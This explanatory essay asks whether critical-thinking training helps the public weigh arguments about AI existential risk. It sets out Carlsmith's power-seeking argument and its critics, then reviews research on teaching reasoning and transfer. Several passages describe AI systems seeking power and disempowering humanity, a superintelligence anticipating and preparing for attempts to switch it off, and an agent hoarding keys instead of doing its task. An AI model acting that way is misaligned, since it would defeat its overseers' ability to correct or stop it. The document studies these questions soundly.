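# Can critical thinking training help the public weigh contested arguments about AI risk?

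## What it means to weigh an AI risk argument well

The most disputed arguments about AI risk concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers and the British government convened an international summit on the subject. Other researchers think the alarm is misplaced. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

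People with no training in the field hear both sides of the debate about AI risk and have to decide what to make of them. One obvious way to help is to teach critical thinking, the deliberate evaluation of claims, evidence and inferences before accepting or rejecting a conclusion. Whether this would work depends on how success is defined. The usual test is to check people's answers against the correct ones, but nobody can yet say whether an estimate of long-run AI risk is right or wrong.

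Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the difficulty to the kind of uncertainty involved. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. If those faces are typical, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the unseen faces. Each figure is a sensible answer to a slightly different question, and they differ because the person hasn't seen half the die. With AI catastrophe, Lohn argues, ignorance outweighs randomness, and there are no repeated past events to learn from. One study found a 250-fold gap between the estimates of a sceptical group and a concerned group, and Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement comes from loose wording.

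So "better judgment" needs some measure other than the right answer. It helps to have a real argument on the table first.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out what he regards as the core case for worry. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the problem. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

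The underlying idea is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a planning system whose goals are somewhat wrong would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively work against the cleanup.

He breaks the case into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, a date he chose partly so that many readers would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The short labels below come from philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

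| Premise | Probability, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
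| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column matters because each figure is conditional. For example, the 40% for disempowerment is the chance of a complete loss of control in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives reasons for most of the figures. He puts the probability that alignment is difficult below one half partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He doubts that a trillion dollars of damage must lead to disempowerment because that is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from defeating everyone.

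Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. When he recalculated with low and high probabilities, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

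### The multiple-stage objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of that arithmetic comes from people far more worried than Carlsmith. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the "multiple-stage fallacy" during the 2016 American primaries. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would clear the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

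Yudkowsky sees three faults in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. He argues that people don't consider how different the world would be if the early stages had all happened, so they set the later probabilities too low. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

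Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, used this against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If a cautious person gives each of *n* steps roughly even odds, the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares fears that the figure mostly reflects the method.

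Carlsmith anticipated the objection. An appendix to his report compresses the case into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which still multiply to about 5%. In his replies to Soares, he adds that some claims do require many things to be true, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The bias can also make the risk look too high. Max Harms, another researcher at the same institute, points out that giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each single year implies a 63% chance of doom over a century.

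The objection shows how an estimate like Carlsmith's could go wrong, but it does not establish that his did, and Silver's bad forecast is only one case. To settle the matter, a reader has to examine the premises. One question is whether runaway AI that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would really have a better than even chance of stopping short of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith conceded some ground on that question and told Soares that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment figure.

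### A sceptical argument, stated with the same care

Thorstad goes after the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Both lean on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and he thinks that people slide from there to something much stronger. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
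3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Evidence that power would help an AI achieve its goals does not show that the AI would try to take over the world, which the case for catastrophe requires. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

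A reader may object that a misaligned AI might have no moral scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, which is misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training can go wrong in odd ways. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, hoarded keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples rely on very simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

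Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. The distinction between wanting some power and wanting all of it is a good one, and anyone who defends the power-seeking premise needs to answer it. The GPT-4o exchange is much weaker evidence, since what a system says about its conduct may not match what it does. Even if every step held, the argument would not show that AI is safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that Thorstad's earlier work is primarily negative: he finds a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, but does not offer a full case that they won't. A reader whom Thorstad convinces should lower the figures for two of Carlsmith's premises.

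The crux between the two arguments is how far the goals of advanced systems will be from human intentions. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

### Four measures that do not need the answer

Discernment is the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, which is different from believing more or less of everything. A test of discernment needs weak arguments from both sides. One popular argument for worry is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so humans should fear building anything cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas humans would design the AI. On the sceptical side, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked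 in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, which by definition plans better than people do, would expect the attempt and prepare for it. Whatever they think about the risk, discerning readers rate the chimpanzee analogy below Carlsmith's six-premise argument, and the off-switch argument below Thorstad's bank argument.

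Testing this skill requires someone to grade the arguments beforehand, and the graders' own views may influence the grades. Swoboda and colleagues judge all three sceptical arguments they examine to be inadequate, and one of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They may still be right, but the potential for bias is a reason to prefer test arguments that people on the same side admit are weak, as Carlsmith admits of the chimpanzee analogy.

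Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Measuring calibration requires questions that resolve soon, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by December or a legislature will pass a certain bill. Silver's 2% was a forecast of this kind, and it resolved within a year. One miss proves little, because 2% events do sometimes happen, but a run of such misses would be strong evidence of poor calibration. A good record on short-term questions is still only indirect evidence about a person's view of 2070, where, in Lohn's terms, most of the die's faces are unseen.

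Consistency means giving the same answer to a question however it is worded, and holding both sides to the same rules. Soares, for example, put the chance of catastrophe at 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version and about 69% using the six-premise version. He had guessed beforehand that the longer version would come out lower, and he took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself. Carlsmith's own rewordings agree with one another, but they are a weaker test because he set out to make them agree.

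Soares also applies the same rules to the chance of survival. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Anyone who accepts multiplication when it yields a 5% chance of doom has to accept it here too, or find a reason why this argument is different. Carlsmith's reason is that humanity might survive without all three conditions. Consistency alone doesn't make someone's conclusions correct, since a person can repeat the same mistake in every argument.

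The remaining measure is whether people revise their beliefs in the right direction and by a sensible amount when evidence arrives. Carlsmith revised his estimate from 5% to over 10%, but his update note doesn't include his reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether the revision was a good one. Revisions are easier to judge when people say in advance what would change their minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI is best understood as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani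 and Narayanan (2026) have since announced a research organisation and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the topics on which the world needs evidence. If that evidence arrives, readers will be able to check whether the three revise their views.

### Why worry is not a score

None of these measures is whether students become more or less worried. Nobody knows the true level of risk, so nobody can tell whether a course that raises its students' estimate of it from 1% to 25% has improved or damaged their judgment.

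A change in worry can also come from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject arguments regardless of their quality. Suppose a student accepts six out of ten strong arguments for AI risk and three out of ten weak ones before a course, and eight strong and five weak ones afterwards. The student is now more worried but no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A course that taught blanket suspicion would leave students less worried and also no better at telling the two apart, though they might well feel that they had become critical thinkers.

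The same probability estimate can reflect very different beliefs about the evidence. Lohn points out that a 25% estimate could come from someone who sees strong evidence on both sides and weighs it at one to three, or from someone who thinks 99.6% of the matter is unknown and splits the rest in the same ratio. The first person thinks catastrophe is fairly implausible, while the second has almost no evidence either way.

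This matters to anyone who runs an awareness campaign, an organised effort to change what the public knows, believes or feels about AI risk, in either direction. If a poll shows that worry rose or fell, the organisers can conclude that they had an effect, but not that anyone now reasons better.

### What might shape a judgment

Judging Carlsmith's case well takes both general reasoning skills and domain knowledge. General reasoning skills, such as spotting fallacies, checking base rates and considering alternatives, are meant to apply to any subject. A reader with those skills can see that the probabilities are conditional and ask whether six steps are too many. To judge whether 40% is a fair figure for alignment difficulty, the reader needs domain knowledge, mainly of how people build, train, test and govern AI systems.

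Other influences have less to do with an argument's content. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants to reach shapes their reasoning. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the aim is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group, which can be a social or professional circle as well as a political party. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk, many of them friends and colleagues, are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and he expects this to affect his thinking in ways he cannot easily correct. Trust in sources also matters, because very few people will ever read his report. Most will hear that one expert takes the danger seriously, or that another thinks it is nonsense, and will believe the one they find more credible.

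These influences are the starting point for four views of how to help the public. The first is that schools and courses can teach general reasoning skills that people then apply to new problems, including AI risk. The second is that reasoning about a subject depends mostly on knowing the subject, so the public needs to learn about AI before it can judge arguments about it. The third, more pessimistic view is that political identity shapes reasoning, and that better reasoning skills may only make people better at defending their side. The fourth is that laypeople cannot settle questions on which specialists disagree, and would do better to learn how to judge sources than arguments.

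## The view that general reasoning skills can be taught

Some rules of inference hold whatever the subject. For example, if a conclusion requires six things all to be true, it can't be more probable than the least probable of the six. People who want to teach general reasoning skills start from rules like this one. Anyone who has mastered it should be able to apply it to Carlsmith's argument without training as an engineer. The philosopher Harvey Siegel makes a similar case for fallacies. Assuming that one event caused another because it happened first is a flaw in an argument's structure, whatever its content, so a person who can spot it in a vitamin advertisement should also spot it in an essay about AI.

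Efforts to teach critical thinking had a civic aim from the beginning. Edward Glaser, whose 1941 dissertation reported an early experiment in teaching it, complained that public schooling had produced a literate electorate in the United States but too few citizens who could evaluate what they read.

The view also needs evidence that teaching people valid rules changes how they think. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan produced some in the 1980s. They argued that people already have rough versions of certain statistical rules, and that instruction sharpens them. One is the law of large numbers, which makes a large sample a better guide than a small one. In experiments from 1986, a short lesson on this law improved people's answers to everyday problems, and worked examples of one kind of problem helped with other kinds. The team also telephoned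 students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students called at the end of term gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than those called at the start. In later work, two years of graduate training in psychology or medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday matters, while two years of chemistry did not. Because the chemistry students had also grown two years older and studied hard, the content of the training is more likely than age or effort to explain the improvement.

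Diane Halpern, another psychologist, accepts that students often fail to apply such lessons outside the classroom, but she regards this as a fault in the teaching. In a 1998 model, she proposed that teachers explain the skills explicitly, encourage students to make the effort, drill them in recognising the same structure in different subjects, and have them monitor their own thinking.

People can hold this view and still think knowledge is important. Robert Ennis, a philosopher who shaped much of the teaching of critical thinking, held that general skills can exist alongside subject-specific knowledge. So the view could still be right even if engineers judge Carlsmith's premises better than laypeople do. It would be doubtful if teaching general skills made no difference to how people handle problems that the course never covered.

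### What the meta-analyses found

Philip Abrami and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal have twice pooled the evidence on critical thinking training. They report effect sizes, written *g* or *d*, which give the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. In 2008 they covered 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found an average effect of 0.34. In 2015 they began with 867 effect sizes, then removed a few implausibly large results, studies without a comparison group, and results from tests that teachers or researchers had written themselves. The remaining 341 averaged 0.30.

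Excluding weaker studies made a small difference. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), Clearing House Unterricht's guide for teachers to the 2015 results, reports an average effect of 0.39 for studies that tested one group before and after a course, 0.33 for studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 for true experiments. Weak designs make the courses look more effective, but the difference is far too small to explain the whole effect.

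An effect of 0.30 is small. It puts the average trained student at about the 62nd percentile of untrained students, compared with the 50th if the course had no effect. According to Clearing House Unterricht, a trained student has about a 60% chance of outscoring an untrained one.

Results also varied widely around the average. In 80 of the 341 comparisons, the trained group did worse than the untrained one. Chance accounts for some of that, but Abrami's team estimated that sampling error could not explain 72% of the variation between results, and they admitted to being "stymied" in trying to explain why some courses failed. The obvious possible explanations were the teaching method and the length of the course.

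| What varied in the 2015 analysis | Effect size (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| **How the course presents the skills** | | |
| General skills alone, with no set subject | 0.26 | 44 |
| Skills made explicit within a subject | 0.29 | 152 |
| A thought-provoking subject, skills left implicit | 0.23 | 61 |
| A separate strand on skills alongside a subject | 0.38 | 84 |
| **What students do more of than the comparison group** | | |
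| Work on realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Discussion | 0.23 | 43 |
| Both | 0.32 | 45 |
| Both, plus one-to-one mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |
| **Length** | | |
| Up to two days | 0.66 | 13 |
| Over two days but under a semester | 0.33 | 99 |
| One semester | 0.27 | 130 |
| More than a semester | 0.23 | 96 |

The table's differences between the four ways of presenting the skills are not statistically significant, and neither are those between course lengths. In the 2008 analysis, courses with a separate strand on skills did clearly better than the rest, but that advantage faded once the team had more studies and stricter rules. The high figure for the shortest courses is based on only 13 results. About the only safe conclusion on length is that longer courses have not been shown to work better, which is encouraging for anyone planning a public campaign.

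Mentoring is the exception, since the effect nearly doubled, to about the 72nd percentile, when students had individual guidance as well as discussions of realistic problems. One example is a web-based course for veterinary students, who worked through exercises on a bulletin board and had to consider questions and comments from classmates and the instructor. It produced an effect of 0.53 compared with unguided online discussion. The 2008 analysis supports this, since courses did best when the teachers had special training. Individual guidance and trained teachers are expensive, and a campaign that reaches people through posters or videos can offer very little of either.

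Most of the evidence is about children and undergraduates, so it may not apply to the wider public. Only 17 of the 341 results came from graduate students and adult learners. Those results averaged 0.21, which Abrami and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, but 17 results are too few to show that adults can't learn.

The choice of test also mattered. On tests tied to the subject of the course, the average effect was 0.57, or 0.40 counting only standardised tests. Some of the gap may reflect tests that closely match what the teacher taught. The gap also gives some evidence for the view that reasoning skills are tied to their subject and often fail to carry over to new ones.

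### Gains over college, and doubts about the tests

*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), by Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel of the University of Minnesota, pooled 71 reports spanning 48 years to estimate how much students improve over a whole degree. Four years of college move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, according to *Study Snapshot*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association. That is about twice the effect of the average course in Abrami's collection. College may not account for all of the gain, because people in their late teens and early twenties might improve anyway.

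Huber and Kuncel also found that colleges that added critical thinking instruction across the curriculum did not necessarily produce larger long-term gains, which is harder for this view to explain. Nursing students, whose programmes put special stress on the skill, gained no more than other students. These findings could fit with Abrami's results if special courses give students a head start and ordinary college lets the rest catch up, or if the benefits of a course fade. In either case, a test at the end of term can overstate how much a course adds in the long run.

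The gains have also shrunk over the decades, perhaps because students now arrive with more of the skills, or because colleges admit more students who are not ready to learn them. Even with a decent average gain, many students still score poorly. In a report quoted by Conversable Economist's *higher education and critical thinking* (2022), 58% of students entering higher education scored in the lowest two categories, as did 47% of those leaving.

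Schoute and Alexander (2025) judge the research itself more harshly in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*. Of the 45 studies of undergraduates they examined from 2010 to 2023, 37 reported at least one benefit, but the methods were often weak. Only four studies were true experiments, and 24 relied solely on students' self-reports, although people are poor judges of their own performance on demanding tasks. Results were positive in 11 of 17 cases where students had to show their thinking on a test, compared with 24 of 30 where they described their own abilities or attitudes. Some researchers also interpreted their results generously. Gholami and colleagues, for example, called a course for nursing students effective although only two of the test's eight subscales showed a change.

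Abrami's 2015 average is less affected by these problems because his team excluded homemade tests and studies without comparison groups. But standardised tests have problems too. Schoute and Alexander cite a validation study that found the popular California Critical Thinking Skills Test too unreliable to assess individuals. Abrami and colleagues concede that such tests focus on a narrow range of skills. Typical items test whether someone can judge if an inference follows, what an argument assumes, or how strong a reason is. A reader of Carlsmith needs all three skills, but each test item has a correct answer in the scoring key, and the person taking the test usually has no stake in that answer.

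### Teaching children to question health claims

The largest trials of anything resembling public training took place in East African schools. Informed Health Choices, a project run by researchers in East Africa and Norway, teaches children to assess claims about medical treatments. Its lessons cover specific concepts, for example that a treatment may do harm, that one person's recovery proves little, and that a fair comparison needs similar groups.

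Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools to use the programme's materials or carry on as usual. In the schools that used them, children aged 10 to 12 followed a comic-book story over nine double periods. A year later, children in both groups took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each of 12 concepts. The trained children averaged 68.7% and the others 53.0%, while guessing alone would earn about 39%. Four in five trained children passed, compared with about half of the others.

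A secondary school version followed, with randomised trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda that involved 244 schools and 11,344 students in total. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results. Teachers attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught ten 40-minute lessons on nine concepts. Students passed the test if they got at least 9 of 18 questions right. After statistical adjustment, the pass rate in schools that taught the lessons was 33 percentage points higher than in the other schools at the end of term, and 26 points higher a year later. The unadjusted pass rates after a year were 52.6% and 28.7%.

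The gap in average scores after a year was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, about twice Abrami's overall average. Random assignment and the long follow-up make this some of the best evidence for the view. Still, the pass mark was modest, and only 15.5% of trained students got at least 14 questions right, the level the researchers called mastery. By the one-year follow-up, 27% of all students had dropped out of the study. The researchers also wrote the test around the concepts in the lessons. A high score shows that a child can apply "compare like with like" to a new health claim, but not that the child would apply it to a claim about schools or software.

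Unlike children in a classroom, members of the public have no teacher, timetable or reason to turn up. The project came closest to testing them with a podcast for the parents of Ugandan primary school children. A podcast is easier to distribute than lessons, but what it teaches seems easier to forget. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports that parents who had listened did much better at first, but that their lead had shrunk substantially a year later.

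### Argument maps and forecasting practice

Argument mapping is closer to the kind of reading that Carlsmith's report requires. A map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the premises beneath it. Premises that support a claim only in combination are grouped together, and each objection is connected to the claim it disputes. In a study published in 2018, Simon Cullen, Adam Elga and colleagues tested the method in a 12-week seminar for Princeton undergraduates. Students used software to map passages from contemporary philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week.

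Students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, such as what an argument takes for granted or what would weaken it. Seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. Markers who did not know which course each essay came from also compared the seminar students' final essays with essays from a parallel lecture course, and preferred the seminar essays by 0.87 standard deviations. The essay result is especially relevant because the markers looked at whether students had understood somebody else's argument, and the seminar students had understood it better.

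These are large effects, and the admission test did not reuse the seminar's material. But the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so keener students may have chosen it. The students were also Princeton undergraduates who received weekly attention from an instructor. That attention may account for a good part of the gain, given what Abrami's team found about mentoring. We don't know whether a member of the public who watched a short video on mapping would improve at all.

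The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested much shorter training. Between 2011 and 2015, it entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, where they estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to revise their forecasts as news arrived, and to review their mistakes.

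The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters had scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. That gain is modest but worthwhile for an hour of training. The forecasters were answering real questions whose answers nobody knew at the time, and this result bears more directly on calibration than any other here.

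Two features of the study complicate its use as evidence for general skills. The module also covered politics, advising people to consider the power players in a dispute and the norms of the institutions involved. And the volunteers were far from typical citizens, since they needed at least a bachelor's degree to enter and liked the subject enough to make forecasts about it for months.

### Using the lessons on Carlsmith's argument

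A reader trained in argument mapping would see that Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its premises, so refuting any one is enough to stop it. A map would also show where each objection belongs. Thorstad's bank example goes under the premise about power-seeking, while Soares's complaint about multiplying stages goes under no premise because it attacks the method. A careful map of the support for the power-seeking premise would reveal the jump in reasoning that Thorstad criticizes.

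The law of large numbers, which Nisbett discusses, helps in judging anecdotes from both sides of the AI risk debate. The agent that hoarded keys is one system in one game, and GPT-4o's reply about curing cancer is one conversation. A trained reader would treat each as an illustration and ask how often such things happen.

The health lessons apply less well to AI risk. Five of the 12 concepts taught in the Ugandan primary schools concern comparisons between treatments, such as the need for similar groups and the weakness of small studies, but nobody can run a controlled trial of how building superhuman AI would affect the world. Other concepts seem to transfer more easily. One is that conflicting interests can produce misleading claims, which gives readers reason to question the interests of companies that sell AI and also of Carlsmith's employer, which funded work on the danger. Another is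 that long use does not prove a treatment safe, so years of harmless chatbots are weak evidence that much more capable systems will be safe.

The idea that expert opinion alone is an unreliable basis for a claim is harder to apply to AI risk. A patient who doubts a doctor's opinion can look for a trial, but a reader who doubts every expert's forecast about AI in 2070 has no comparable evidence to check and may end up dismissing both sides. Doubt was a good default for the Ugandan children because, as Nsangi and colleagues point out, unsupported claims about treatments are everywhere. Readers need to doubt more selectively when the dispute is between specialists who have each thought hard about the question.

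Forecasting practice would help a reader ask what to compare Carlsmith's figures with. One person might pick earlier technologies that people feared, most of which did not end in disaster. Another might pick cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities, and an hour's training can't teach a reader which is right. Volunteers in the tournaments could learn from questions that closed within months, but Carlsmith's question doesn't close until 2070.

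A course in probability would not resolve the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, who already know these rules. Both multiplied probabilities for the same six premises, but they reached very different results because they started with different probabilities. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to build capable systems that don't seek power and how far a failure would spread before people stopped it.

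## The view that knowledge of the subject matters more

The remaining disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about AI itself, as John McPeck would have expected. McPeck, a philosopher of education at the University of Western Ontario, thought that critical thinking depends mainly on knowledge of the field in question. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, he compared general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". People can run fast or type fast, but nobody supposes that a single skill of speed lies behind both. He thought it just as odd to suppose that a single skill of "evaluating evidence" lies behind good work in both history and chemistry.

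McPeck believed that critical thinking tests hide this problem. "Recognising an assumption" describes an achievement, like reaching the top of a mountain, which a climber may do on foot or by helicopter. People who spot assumptions in different subjects may likewise be doing quite different things. He also looked up why the Watson-Glaser, a widely used test, measures the five abilities it does. Its manual took them from an earlier list of abilities that "appear to be related to the concept of critical thinking".

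Robert Ennis, the defender of general skills, objected that McPeck had no data and that only data could settle the matter. McPeck replied that he and Ennis disagreed about what would count as data. He compared their dispute to one between a Freudian, who considers patients cured when their neurosis stops troubling them, and a behaviourist, who considers them cured only when the behaviour stops. McPeck has a point, since a test made up of logic puzzles will favour a course in logic. But his reply also weakens his own case, because if tests can't show that general courses work, they can't easily show that a history degree teaches people to think critically about history either.

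McPeck also argued that a course on thinking in general has no content, because "thinking is always thinking about X" (quoted in *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a handbook that defends general courses). The conclusion doesn't follow. Writing is always about something too, yet a lesson on clear sentences can improve both a lab report and a letter of complaint.

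Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, gave stronger support for a similar view by drawing on experiments. In his 2007 article *Critical Thinking*, which the education website Reading Rockets has reprinted, he asked whether critical thinking can be taught and answered "not really". He argued that teachers can remind students to look at an issue from several perspectives until they know that they should, but students who know little about the issue still won't be able to, and others won't think to try. He described a student who has learned to discuss the American Revolution from both the British and the American side but never wonders how Germans saw the Second World War.

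### Why lessons fail to carry over

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a trained skill to new problems. Transfer is near if the new problems resemble those used in training and far if they don't. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021), by van Peppen and colleagues, uses a model with three stages, in which people have to recognise that something they learned is relevant, recall it, and apply it to the new case.

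Suppose someone has learned from a lesson on medicine that a fair comparison needs similar groups, and then reads that one company's AI model is safer than another's because it has caused fewer accidents. They have to recognise that this is the same kind of comparison and recall the rule. To apply it, they also have to know what would make the two models' records comparable, which a lesson on medicine can't teach them. The relevant factors include how many people use each model, what each can do without supervision, and how hard anyone has looked for accidents.

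The classic evidence on the recognition stage comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Students first memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. Gick and Holyoak then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

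When the researchers hinted that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved the problem. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and the researchers suspected that only one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. The samples were tiny, but Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, summarise the typical results as about 75% success with a hint, 30% without one, and 10% among people who never read the story.

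The two problems share a deep structure, a central target surrounded by something fragile. Their surface details differ, since one is about soldiers and the other about medicine, and such details seem to strongly affect what people recall. To test this, Holyoak and Koh wrote several versions of a story about repairing the filament inside a sealed light bulb. When the repair used lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays, and the danger was breaking the glass, 69% of students then solved the tumour problem without a hint. When the researchers changed the lasers to ultrasound and removed the danger to the glass, only 13% did. After a hint, the choice between lasers and ultrasound no longer made much difference, but removing the danger to the glass still did.

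Van Peppen's team tried to find out which of the three stages causes the trouble in critical thinking courses. They ran one experiment in a laboratory with 196 psychology students and another in a classroom with 104 biology and chemistry students. Everyone took a test, watched a 15-minute video on judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, practised on four problems with feedback, and took a second test. In these problems, the valid conclusions were hard to believe and the invalid ones sounded true.

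The second test had three parts. One contained the same kind of problem with new stories. For near transfer, students judged arguments inside short news items. For far transfer, they had to work out how to check a rule. In one example, the rule was that a hospital performs an autopsy whenever a death looks unnatural, and students chose which of four files to open. (They needed the file marked "unnatural death" and the one marked "no autopsy".)

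| Average share of available points | Laboratory: before | Laboratory: after | Classroom: before | Classroom: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 42% | 65% | 38% | 65% |
| Near transfer | 25% | 61% | 22% | 52% |
| Far transfer | 17% | 35% | 17% | 36% |

The researchers randomly assigned students to receive different amounts of help with the transfer problems. Some got none, some were told that the rules from the video were relevant, some also had to write the rules down from memory, and some were given the rules on paper. If students were failing to recognise or recall the rules, the help should have raised their scores. It made no significant difference in either experiment, so van Peppen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was applying the rules.

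That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The chance of detecting a small benefit from the help was only 47% in the laboratory experiment and 25% in the classroom experiment. Laboratory students who remembered more of the rules also did better on the news items, which suggests that recall mattered too. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice.

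The results also seem to conflict with Gick and Holyoak's, where students failed at recognition and needed little more than a hint. The likely reason is that van Peppen's students had just watched a video on critical thinking and knew they were being tested on it. Someone who reads an argument about AI in a newspaper is more like Gick and Holyoak's students without the hint, and may also have trouble using the rule once they remember it, as van Peppen's students did. Willingham's article describes another experiment, in which people had to work out the size of a marching band after reading the solution to a problem about garden vegetables that used the same mathematics. Telling them that the two problems were similar raised the success rate only from 19% to 35%.

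None of this proves that people need domain knowledge, because they might get better at applying rules by practising on more varied examples. Willingham has moved some way towards the other side. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), he accepts that some principles hold in every field, and that people who compare two solved problems with the same structure are more likely to use the solution later. He still thinks that many principles are useless without knowledge of the subject. Every scientist knows that a control group should match the treated group in all relevant ways, but only someone who has read the research on learning knows which characteristics are relevant to learning.

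### Do subject-specific gains support this view?

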